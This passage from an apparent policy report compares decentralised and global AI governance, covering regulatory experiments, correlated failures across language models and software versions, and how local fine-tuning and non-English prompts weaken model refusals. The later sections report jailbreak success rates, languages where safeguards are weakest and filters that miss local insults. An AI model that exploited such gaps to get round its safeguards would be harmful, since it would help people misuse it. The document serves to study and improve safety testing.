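Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, applies the laboratory argument to AI. She thinks America's decentralised approach allows more local experimentation than China's centralised one and makes regulation more resilient. The decentralised approach does produce variety, but regions can learn from it only if somebody compares the results.

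Jurisdictions already copy one another's AI laws, sometimes before there are any results to compare. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law regulating developers of the most advanced models, with agreed changes that brought it close to one California had adopted in September. California's law hadn't yet taken effect, so New York could learn from its drafting and the political fight over it, but not from its effects on companies or safety.

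Model adaptation is a better example. Indonesian developers built a version of Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION, which let them use work that Singapore had already funded. Language skills are fairly easy to test, which helps one country judge whether another's model is worth copying.

This case also goes against the theory, which predicts that Singapore would make its model ill-suited to its neighbours. Singapore instead paid for a model that covers their languages and published the weights. A small country may gain influence or goodwill from being copied, and Callander and Harstad's basic theoretical model doesn't include such benefits. One example doesn't show that governments would share the results of a failed safety rule as freely, since those results could embarrass them.

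### Rules on chatbots for children

Rules on children's use of chatbots are fairly similar to Brandeis's ice licences. One country could ban companion chatbots for under-16s, another could require a parent's consent, and a third could make chatbots end a conversation after an hour. Each rule mainly affects children in that country, and the government can repeal it. Such restrictions can be lifted quickly. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked, partly over the lack of age checks, and let it return about four weeks later after OpenAI made changes. On the scale of three grades of harm, the harm from a bad rule would usually be local and recoverable.

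Measuring the results would be harder. Suppose that chatbots contribute to serious harm for one in 10,000 teenage users a year. A country with a million such users would have about 100 cases a year, and if a new rule halved that number, officials would probably notice. A country with 50,000 users would have about five, and a fall to two or three could easily be chance. Small countries would have to pool their data, which means agreeing beforehand on what counts as a case.

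The Chinese trials suggest two further problems. The countries that volunteer might be rich ones with good mental health services, where almost any rule would look successful. A company that wanted a lenient rule to spread might give the trial country extra moderators, then withdraw them once other countries had adopted the rule. Independent researchers could reduce both problems by choosing comparison countries in advance and recording what the company spends.

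Comparisons would also be easier if the countries used the same underlying model. If three countries apply different age rules to one model, a difference in harm is more likely to come from the rules. When each country has its own model, with different training and filters, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. The laboratory argument therefore supports local rules on a shared model more than it supports separate models. Separate models are useful for testing the models themselves, such as whether one way of training them leads to fewer harmful answers.

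### Release of a dangerous capability

Suppose a region wants to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and calls this an experiment in openness. If it goes wrong, the harm won't stay in the region, and nobody can recall the weights. Harmonising after a trial might improve rules for children, but it is no use here because a common rule adopted afterwards can't undo the release.

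Cai and Treisman's model helps explain why a region might go ahead anyway. In one extension, each trial has a harmful spillover on other districts, as when one district relaxes its pollution controls and smog drifts over the border. The size of this harm doesn't affect how many trials self-governing districts run, because none of them bears the damage it does elsewhere.

For example, suppose there are twenty regions, and one can release open weights that bring it a benefit worth 10 but cause an expected harm of 2 in every region, including its own. The region gains 8 overall, so it publishes, even though the world as a whole loses 30. Other regions would also benefit from the open weights, which reduces the world's loss, but the region making the decision has no reason to check whether those benefits outweigh the harm. Self-government can therefore lead to too many dangerous experiments,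 even though it leads to too few useful ones.

The early results could also mislead everyone. If each release had a 1 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the first twenty would still have an 82 percent chance of passing without one. Other regions would see twenty successes and conclude that caution was unnecessary, and they might not change their minds until a release led to a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

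Regions can still learn about dangerous capabilities if they test models before release. Several regions could test the same model in secure facilities, each using its own method to determine whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, and then compare which methods detected the most. If the model stayed secured until the comparison was finished, a region with a poor method would lose some time and money but could replace the method.

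## Whether many systems contain errors or multiply them

If a country's own model goes wrong, that country may be the only one to suffer. Critics of relying on a single system often compare it to farming a single crop. A disease that kills one variety of wheat ruins a country that grows only that variety, but a country that grows twenty loses only part of its harvest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about AI. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin services in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it.

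The comparison with wheat works only if a disaster requires many failures, the systems fail for different reasons, and the damage stays where it began.

### How many failures make a disaster

Suppose each of N systems fails in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. If any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If a catastrophe requires all of them to fail, the risk is pᴺ. For the earlier example of twenty regions with a 5 percent failure rate, these formulas give 64 percent and practically zero. The risk from one global system with the same failure rate is 5 percent in both cases.

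The weakest assumption here is that the systems fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one flaw or event makes several systems fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at airlines, hospitals and banks that otherwise had little to do with one another. Suppose a shared flaw has a 2.5 percent chance each year of bringing down all twenty systems, and each system also has its own 2.5 percent chance of failing for an unrelated reason. Each system still fails in about 5 percent of years.

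| What causes a catastrophe | One global system | Twenty independent systems | Twenty systems with half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one region's failure | 5% | 64% | 41% |
| Three or more regions failing in a year | 5% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| All twenty regions failing in a year | 5% | practically 0 | 2.5% |

Sharing a flaw lowers the risk when a single failure is more than the world can absorb, because the failures bunch together into fewer years. It raises the risk when only the failure of all twenty systems would be too much, and adding more systems then can't push the risk below 2.5 percent. The middle row shows that the benefit of having many systems depends on how many failures the world can absorb. If three regions failing in the same year is too many, twenty independent systems are slightly worse than one global system. If the world can cope with three but not four, their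 risk drops to 1.6 percent.

A model that helps someone make a contagious pathogen belongs in the top row, and a later section covers such dangers. Few real failures belong strictly in the bottom row, but some come close. If twenty countries use AI to plan their grain imports and one plans badly, it can quickly buy grain from the others. A famine would require many countries to plan badly at once. Most failures fall between the two rows. For example, banks can route payments around one country's outage, but probably not around ten.

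The table's figures also depend on regional developers being as careful as global ones. If each regional system had a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure among twenty independent systems would be 88 percent. The chance of all twenty failing would still be negligible, so carelessness matters most for dangers where a single failure is enough to cause the harm.

### Whether separate work fails separately

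Two failures are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Software engineers used to assume that programs written by separate teams failed independently. They proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a thousand tries and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together once in a million.

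In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran each version through a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and all 27 were right more than 99 percent of the time.

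If the students' 27 programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees or the angle at an outer one is zero, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Having the same teacher doesn't explain the shared faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

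Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. Still, it was a single experiment with small programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, a million tests would have produced about 115 shared failures, but there were 429. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which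 is sometimes a different circle. Even among the pairs from different coding tools whose failures could be compared, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same tests.

Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did little to correct the mistake that many programs shared, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

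However, a correct answer from Indonesia's model doesn't help a Chilean who gets a wrong one from Chile's unless somebody compares the two. Chile could get the benefit of comparison by checking important answers against several foreign models, whether or not it has a model of its own.

Independence is also impossible to verify for the failures that matter most. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had over a thousand. Nobody can count shared catastrophes that way, so any figure for how independent national models are in their catastrophic failures is a guess.

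### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how often models share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

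Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared a network design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance given each model's accuracy. As models improve, they might therefore fail less often but in more similar ways.

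One way to express this likeness is to ask how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from American, Chinese and French developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the number of effective votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A φ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means that the models always fail together. Here φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Twenty equally similar models would be worth 2.4, and no number of them could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one.

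Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, since people also disagreed about many of the items. There is less room for reasonable disagreement in mathematics, where Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent).

Chen also found that this was about 2.5 times what the similarity between pairs of models would suggest. Seventeen cases are few, so the multiple is rough, but the reason for the gap is important for anyone counting on diversity. Suppose three models face four equally common kinds of problem:

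- In one world, one kind defeats the first and second models, another defeats the first and third, another defeats the second and third, and the last defeats none of them.
- In another world, one kind defeats all three models, and each of the other kinds defeats a different one.

In both worlds, each of the three models fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time. The three never all fail together in the first world, but they do a quarter of the time in the second. Governments that compare their models two at a time could therefore miss a weakness that all the models share.

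*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the idea that models are too alike. Two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest question in an exam, so shared errors alone don't show copying. When Jo and colleagues accounted for how hard each question was and how tempting its wrong answers were, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

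Their method could also hide similarities between models, because it estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues examined only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison.

The risk of a joint disaster doesn't depend on whether models fail together because a problem is hard or because they were trained in similar ways. Knight and Leveson likewise said of their programs that what counts in operation is that they fail on the same input. The remedy does depend on the cause. If twenty models fail because the problem is hard, training them separately won't help much, but making each model better might help.

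Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a way to compare these two remedies. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similarity between the models. Among 15 open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared errors differed little, at 9.8 percent for the same family and 8.9 percent for different families. A second method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity gave slightly more shared errors for different families (8.9 percent) than for the same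 family (8.4 percent).

The formula helps explain why. Say a country checks its main model with a second one, and each accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept a false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Switching to an equally good checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, cuts this to 8.2 percent. But if the new checker is weaker and accepts 30 percent of false claims, the rate rises to 10.8 percent. Most national models are well behind the leading ones, so a country that uses one as a checker could easily lose more from its lower accuracy than it gains from its independence.

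These studies used questions with known answers, and none measured how often models jointly cause serious harm. Two models could share a misconception about geometry and still respond quite differently to a criminal's request. The results are good evidence against assuming by default that models fail independently, but we can't use them to estimate whether the shared part of catastrophic risk is a tenth or nine-tenths.

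### The cost of relying on one system when nothing breaks

Relying on one system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, can be harmful even without a sudden failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter.

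If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own recruiter and the recruiters prefer different people, the second firm gets its recruiter's first choice, who under fairly general conditions is better on average than that recruiter's second choice would be. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the recruiters, its extra accuracy doesn't make up for losing the second opinion. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and make worse hires on average than if both had used recruiters. If the algorithm is much more accurate, they make better hires.

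Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real CVs and language models. Each of twenty firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were presumably unsuited to the job, so twenty excellent recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

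Raghavan has since taken a milder view. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people are left out either way. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that in its model of hiring, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

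Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms together contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality. They reply that a single system could combine them, although they are unsure whether this would be practical. A global AI company could do something similar by running several differently trained models and stopping to check when the models disagree. This diversity doesn't have to follow national borders, and a company that compares its models' answers directly may benefit more from it than twenty countries that don't compare theirs.

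A single system may also be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to trace when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when many interacting algorithms do. The same could hold for flaws in AI models. A developer that finds a flaw in a global model it runs on its own servers can fix it for every country at once.

### What makes regional models alike

The most obvious reason systems make similar errors is that they share a base model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research by Bommasani and colleagues on the component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that systems built from the same parts tend to fail the same people. For example, Meta built a version of Llama that can interpret images on top of an earlier text-only version. In Kim and colleagues' data, when both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the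 time. An adapted model starts with the mistakes of its base, though further training on a local language would presumably change more answers than adding image interpretation did.

At least 14 national projects use a version of Llama, so many countries' models share its flaws. Some others have turned to Chinese open models. Singapore switched to Qwen, which makes its model less like those of countries that still use Llama. But if most of those countries also switched to Qwen, they would share Qwen's flaws instead.

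Countries that adapt the same open-weight model can share a flaw that no one can fix for all of them at once. If Meta found a serious fault in Llama, it couldn't correct the copies that governments already have. Each project would have to notice the warning, retrain its model and replace the old version. Nobody could be sure whom to warn, because about 17 national projects haven't disclosed which model they built on. Local training could also create faults that the base model never had, such as weaker safeguards, which the next section discusses.

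Some models are related in ways that are hard to see. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, but knew of no public statement that the two were related. A regulator who counted developers would have counted these models separately.

Distillation can create this kind of hidden connection. It means training one model on another's outputs, such as having a new model imitate a stronger one's answers to a million questions. This is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers, but the new model also learns the stronger one's mistakes. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable weaknesses might pass unnoticed from a large model to every model distilled from it. Testing the new models one by one wouldn't reveal whether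 the same attack works on all of them.

Distillation also weakens the case for treating models trained from scratch as independent. Suppose Brazil and Kenya each pretrain a model on their own texts, then train it how to answer using examples written by the same American model. The two models would have separate weights, but their way of answering would come from the same source. An entry test like South Korea's, which requires newly initialised weights, wouldn't detect this on its own.

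Models from unrelated families can also become alike, because their developers use many of the same web pages and reward similar behaviour. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on trading decisions in 64 scenarios and compared the part of each decision not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. This part was more alike among more capable models. Sharing a developer made no clear difference, though a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed with only seven models.

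Even different models can fail together if someone feeds them the same false information. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. They then gave every AI trader commentary claiming that the asset's reported value was 25–30 percent higher than its true worth. When AI made all the trades, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixture would have done, but the false commentary misled all three models tested, which came from two companies. A convincing hoax about a bank could likewise mislead a dozen national models that read the same news.

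A shared base model therefore explains only part of the similarity between systems. Avoiding a common base is worthwhile because it removes the flaws that come from that base, but the resulting model may still have learned from the same web pages, teacher model and news.

### Whether a failure stays inside a border

Regional systems contain errors only if the damage stays in the region, and damage spread by software often doesn't. In June 2017, attackers hid malware in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The malware, known as NotPetya, spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. One of them was the shipping company Maersk, which lost the use of its computers at ports on several continents, affecting customers as far away as Los Angeles.

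AI gives regional failures more ways to spread across borders. If a national coding model often writes insecure code, local programmers may publish that code and foreign companies may build it into their products. Withdrawing the model won't remove the code. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software themselves, can do harm abroad more directly. If an Indonesian company's agent misreads contracts and cancels hundreds of orders with Brazilian suppliers, those suppliers lose the business even if Brazil has an excellent model of its own.

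In the earlier example, twenty independent systems harm one region a year on average, the same as one global system. But if each regional failure also does equal harm in four other regions, chosen at random, having many systems multiplies the errors. The twenty systems then harm about 4.5 regions a year, and any one region's yearly risk rises from 5 to 22 percent.

Harm that crosses a border is often milder than harm at home, which would make the difference smaller. The difference also depends on how the systems are used. Bad advice in a local dialect, a slanted school lesson or a wrong answer about national tax law will mostly stay within the region, while a security flaw, a market panic or a pathogen will probably spread beyond it.

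The best protection against harm that spreads between regions may be the ability to cut a connection quickly. A bank can limit how much an agent may spend without a person's approval, and a country can suspend foreign agents' access to its payment system. Both work only if someone notices the failure in time, so they depend on prompt warning from the region where it began. These measures would also work against a global model's agents, and a country doesn't need its own model to use them.

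## What local adaptation does to a model's safeguards

Training a model on local material can weaken the safeguards it inherited, so a regional model may be more likely to fail than the model it was built on. Leaving a global model unchanged is also risky, because safeguards built mainly in English can miss harm that local people would recognise at once.

### How harmless training changes refusals

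A model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it does. Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts those weights to make the example answers more likely. If the examples are all answers to ordinary requests, such as recipes, letters and homework questions, none of them trains the model to refuse a dangerous request. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals even when nobody intends it and the data contains nothing harmful.

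*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on harmless data disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals. On this account the damage is repairable, which fits the evidence that developers can restore lost refusals.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether safeguards weaken because of the new material or the training process itself. They trained one version of a small Llama model on human-written answers to ordinary questions and another on the model's own answers to the same questions. The version trained on human answers complied with far more harmful requests, which suggests that the new content was the main cause. A regional developer can't avoid new content, because adding it is the reason for adapting the model.

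### The same data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that the language of the training also affects a model's safeguards. They started with six models, two each from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They used an AI model to write 1,000 everyday questions and answers in English, checked that none concerned safety, and had the set translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

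They trained each of the six models in each of the nine languages with three random seeds (which vary the chance elements of training), and ran every combination with one pass through the data and again with three. That produced 324 models. The six originals and 27 runs with other settings brought the total to 357.

Each model then received 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, both in English and in the language it was trained in. Native speakers had checked the translations and rewritten the poor ones. A separate AI model judged whether each answer complied with the request.

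After one pass through the Portuguese data, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When tested in English, the versions of this model trained in other languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. A developer who tested only in English could have concluded that local training had made the model safer.

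The smallest Gemma and Qwen models moved in opposite directions. The table gives the share of harmful requests they complied with, before and after one pass of training:

| Model and training language | English test, before | English test, after | Local test, before | Local test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
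| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The drops in Qwen's harmful answers are probably not a safety improvement. The model also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general abilities were collapsing. A model that can no longer write useful answers will score well on a test that counts only harmful ones.

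Some of the rises may have a similarly innocent explanation. The original models usually complied less in other languages than in English, perhaps because they were worse at those languages. Training may have made them better at Portuguese, and so more able to give a harmful answer. The harm to a scam victim is the same whether the model became more willing or more able to help the scammer.

Testing only in the local language isn't enough. After adaptation, every version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with more harmful requests in English, but only the Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish versions did so in their own training language. Someone who wants help with a crime can use whichever language works, so the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest matters more than the average across languages.

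A developer also can't judge the damage by how much the training changed the model internally. In five of the six models, training in English caused the largest shift in the internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate.

### Larger models and longer training

The six models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and some were small enough to run on a phone. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller check on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion, using only English and Hindi and a gentler form of training. The Llama model again complied with more harmful requests in English, and the Qwen models with fewer. The effect persists at 14 billion parameters, but that is only about half the size of the May 2026 version of SEA-LION.

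Fraser and colleagues describe work by Qi and colleagues in which OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary questions and answers. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so one can't use it to predict what would happen to a frontier model today.

Careful training may do less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on English tasks such as school mathematics, and measured accuracy and safety over five passes through the training data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, when the models were usually best at their tasks, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. The tests were only in English, so they could not have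 detected a rise like the one in Portuguese.

Measurement errors could account for some of the disagreement between studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and that the automated judge labeled many of these replies unsafe. Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of a model, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the copies' compliance with harmful requests ranged from 73 to 82 percent. A developer who trains one model and tests it once therefore can't distinguish a small loss of safety from chance variation.

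### Harms that safeguards built in English miss

Safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English even if nobody adapts the model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 (about 9 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Because the English sample was small, the true English rate could be as high as 4 percent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

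Translated requests also leave out harms that depend on local speech. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study by researchers at Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, looked for these harms in prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and posts from a popular local forum. It reports that Meta's Llama Guard filter caught only 56 percent of the harmful prompts in the test. About 69 percent of the prompts the filter missed used a kind of rhetorical question common on Taiwanese forums, in which someone presents an insult as idle curiosity. Others used Taiwanese Hokkien slang for sex, spelled with similar-sounding Chinese characters.

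Chu and colleagues then trained the filter on 16,267 local prompts, using a single graphics processor. It caught 94 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the safe ones, down from 2.6 percent before the training. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts caught more harmful prompts but also wrongly flagged more safe ones (1.7 percent). The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and most of the harmful prompts written by real users came from one forum, so the filter might do worse on other text, such as messages between teenagers.

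Filters can also block too much. In its strict setting, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard blocked 21 safe prompts in the Taiwanese test, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A country that uses a foreign filter may therefore get another country's political taboos along with the filter's protection against crime.

Taiwan could place its own filter in front of a global model, so the need to catch local harms is a better argument for local filters than for local models. A filter works only if the company running the model cooperates, and anyone who downloads open weights can leave it out. Filters also don't cover every language. *SEA-Guard* (2026), the paper on AI Singapore's filter, lists eight supported languages but says that Khmer, Lao and hundreds of other languages and dialects in the region still lack support.

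### Why a regional model scores badly

A regional model might do badly on a safety test for any of three reasons, each with a different remedy. If adaptation damaged its refusals, the developer could change the training method. If the base model was already weak in the local language, the developer could choose a better base. If the developer put little work into safety, it could do more safety training.

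The best comparison of regional models comes from Indonesia. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, put about 2,000 prompts in formal Indonesian to ten models, and another 500 in up to five language varieties, including Javanese and Sundanese. Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model built from Qwen2.5, gave the most unsafe answers. The table compares three regional models with global models from the same families, on the larger set of prompts:

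| Regional model | Unsafe answers | Related global model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 (8B) | 36.7% | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 21.1% |
| Sahabat-AI (9B) | 19.3% | Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% |
| SeaLLMs-v3 (7B) | 8.5% | Qwen2.5 (7B), a newer generation than its base | 21.1% |

A weak base model can't fully explain the scores of Sailor2 and Sahabat-AI, because the related global models did much better on the same prompts. SeaLLMs-v3 shows that a regional model doesn't have to be less safe. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the developers of SeaLLMs-v3 changed only a small set of weights they had identified as specific to each language. This may have protected the model's refusals, but its later safety training could also explain them.

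"Unsafe" has a broad meaning in these figures. About 40 percent of the full set of prompts concerned specifically Indonesian sensitivities, such as religion, ethnicity and the supernatural. The rules counted an answer as harmful if it presented a supernatural claim as scientific fact or supported a region's separation from Indonesia. A supporter of Papuan independence might consider an answer supporting separation legitimate politics. A high score therefore reflects both real dangers and breaches of contested local norms.

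Azmi and colleagues gave Sailor2 one pass of safety training on 2,014 examples in formal Indonesian. Its unsafe answers to 500 prompts in that language fell from 201 to 35. They also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, although the training included neither language. On prompts about malicious uses, such as help with illegal activities, unsafe answers in formal Indonesian fell from 39 to 1. The model's scores on general Indonesian tests barely changed.

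These results probably overstate how well the training would work in practice. GPT-4o wrote the safe answers that Sailor2 learned from and also judged the results. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and none of the test prompts used the more elaborate tricks people try when a model refuses.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against Meta's Llama3-8B, and two to three times as often against Thai and Nordic models built from it. The adapted models also did no better than the original on multiple-choice questions about Thai and Norwegian society, so by that measure their weaker safeguards did not come with better local knowledge.

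Chae and colleagues note that neither model's makers documented any safety measures. The comparison with Llama makes it unlikely that a weak base model is the explanation, but it doesn't show whether adaptation weakened existing safeguards or the makers failed to add their own. If the makers started from the raw pretrained version of Llama, the model had no safety training to lose, and its refusals depended entirely on what they added.

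Real regional projects also train models much more extensively than Hawkins and colleagues did with their 1,000 examples. *OpenSeal* describes how Southeast Asian developers continue a model's pretraining on regional text and then teach it to answer questions again. For one Gemma-based version of SEA-LION, the continued pretraining alone used about 500 billion tokens. The Hawkins study isolates the effect of adaptation because it compares the same model before and after identical training. But nobody in that study tried to preserve the model's refusals, which a responsible regional developer would try to do.

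A lack of local safety training probably explains a good part of Sailor2's score, since adding a small amount removed about four-fifths of its unsafe answers in formal Indonesian. This isn't proof, because the added training could instead have repaired damage from adaptation. A better experiment would be to give two copies of a model the same regional training, add safety examples to only one, and test both after every stage.

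### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models, and the institutes have formed an international network. In a joint exercise in February 2025, Singapore's institute tested two global open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and people who knew each language then checked the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*).

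On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

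The institutes also compared an AI judge with the human checkers. The two disagreed on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of Telugu answers. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. These disagreement rates are larger than many of the safety differences developers want to measure, so a regional developer can't rely on an automated judge alone.

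Most of the results came from a single run. Neither model was a regional adaptation, so the exercise is evidence about how good a base model is in different languages, not about what local training does to it. In July 2025 the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), ran a further exercise on AI agents. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they found no later published round.

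### What to test before release, and who can do it

To find out whether adaptation weakened a model's safeguards, a regional developer would first need to test the original and adapted models on the same prompts. The prompts should cover English, every language used in training and any other language that many users speak, and they should include colloquial as well as formal speech. Sahabat-AI gave unsafe answers to 13.6 percent of prompts in formal Indonesian, 19.8 percent in colloquial Indonesian and 34.8 percent in Sundanese.

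The tests should include both locally written and translated prompts. They should also include harmless requests, to catch a model that only looks safe because it has stopped working. A developer that relies on a filter should test the model with and without it. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after each update, because even new training on harmless data can change the results.

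Checking the answers is laborious but feasible. If a developer runs 440 prompts three times in each of eight languages, someone has to read 10,560 answers, which takes 176 hours at one minute each. Testing the original model too would double this. A national institute could manage that, but a start-up with 20 employees would struggle to do it for every update, and would need readers who know the slang and the law for all eight languages.

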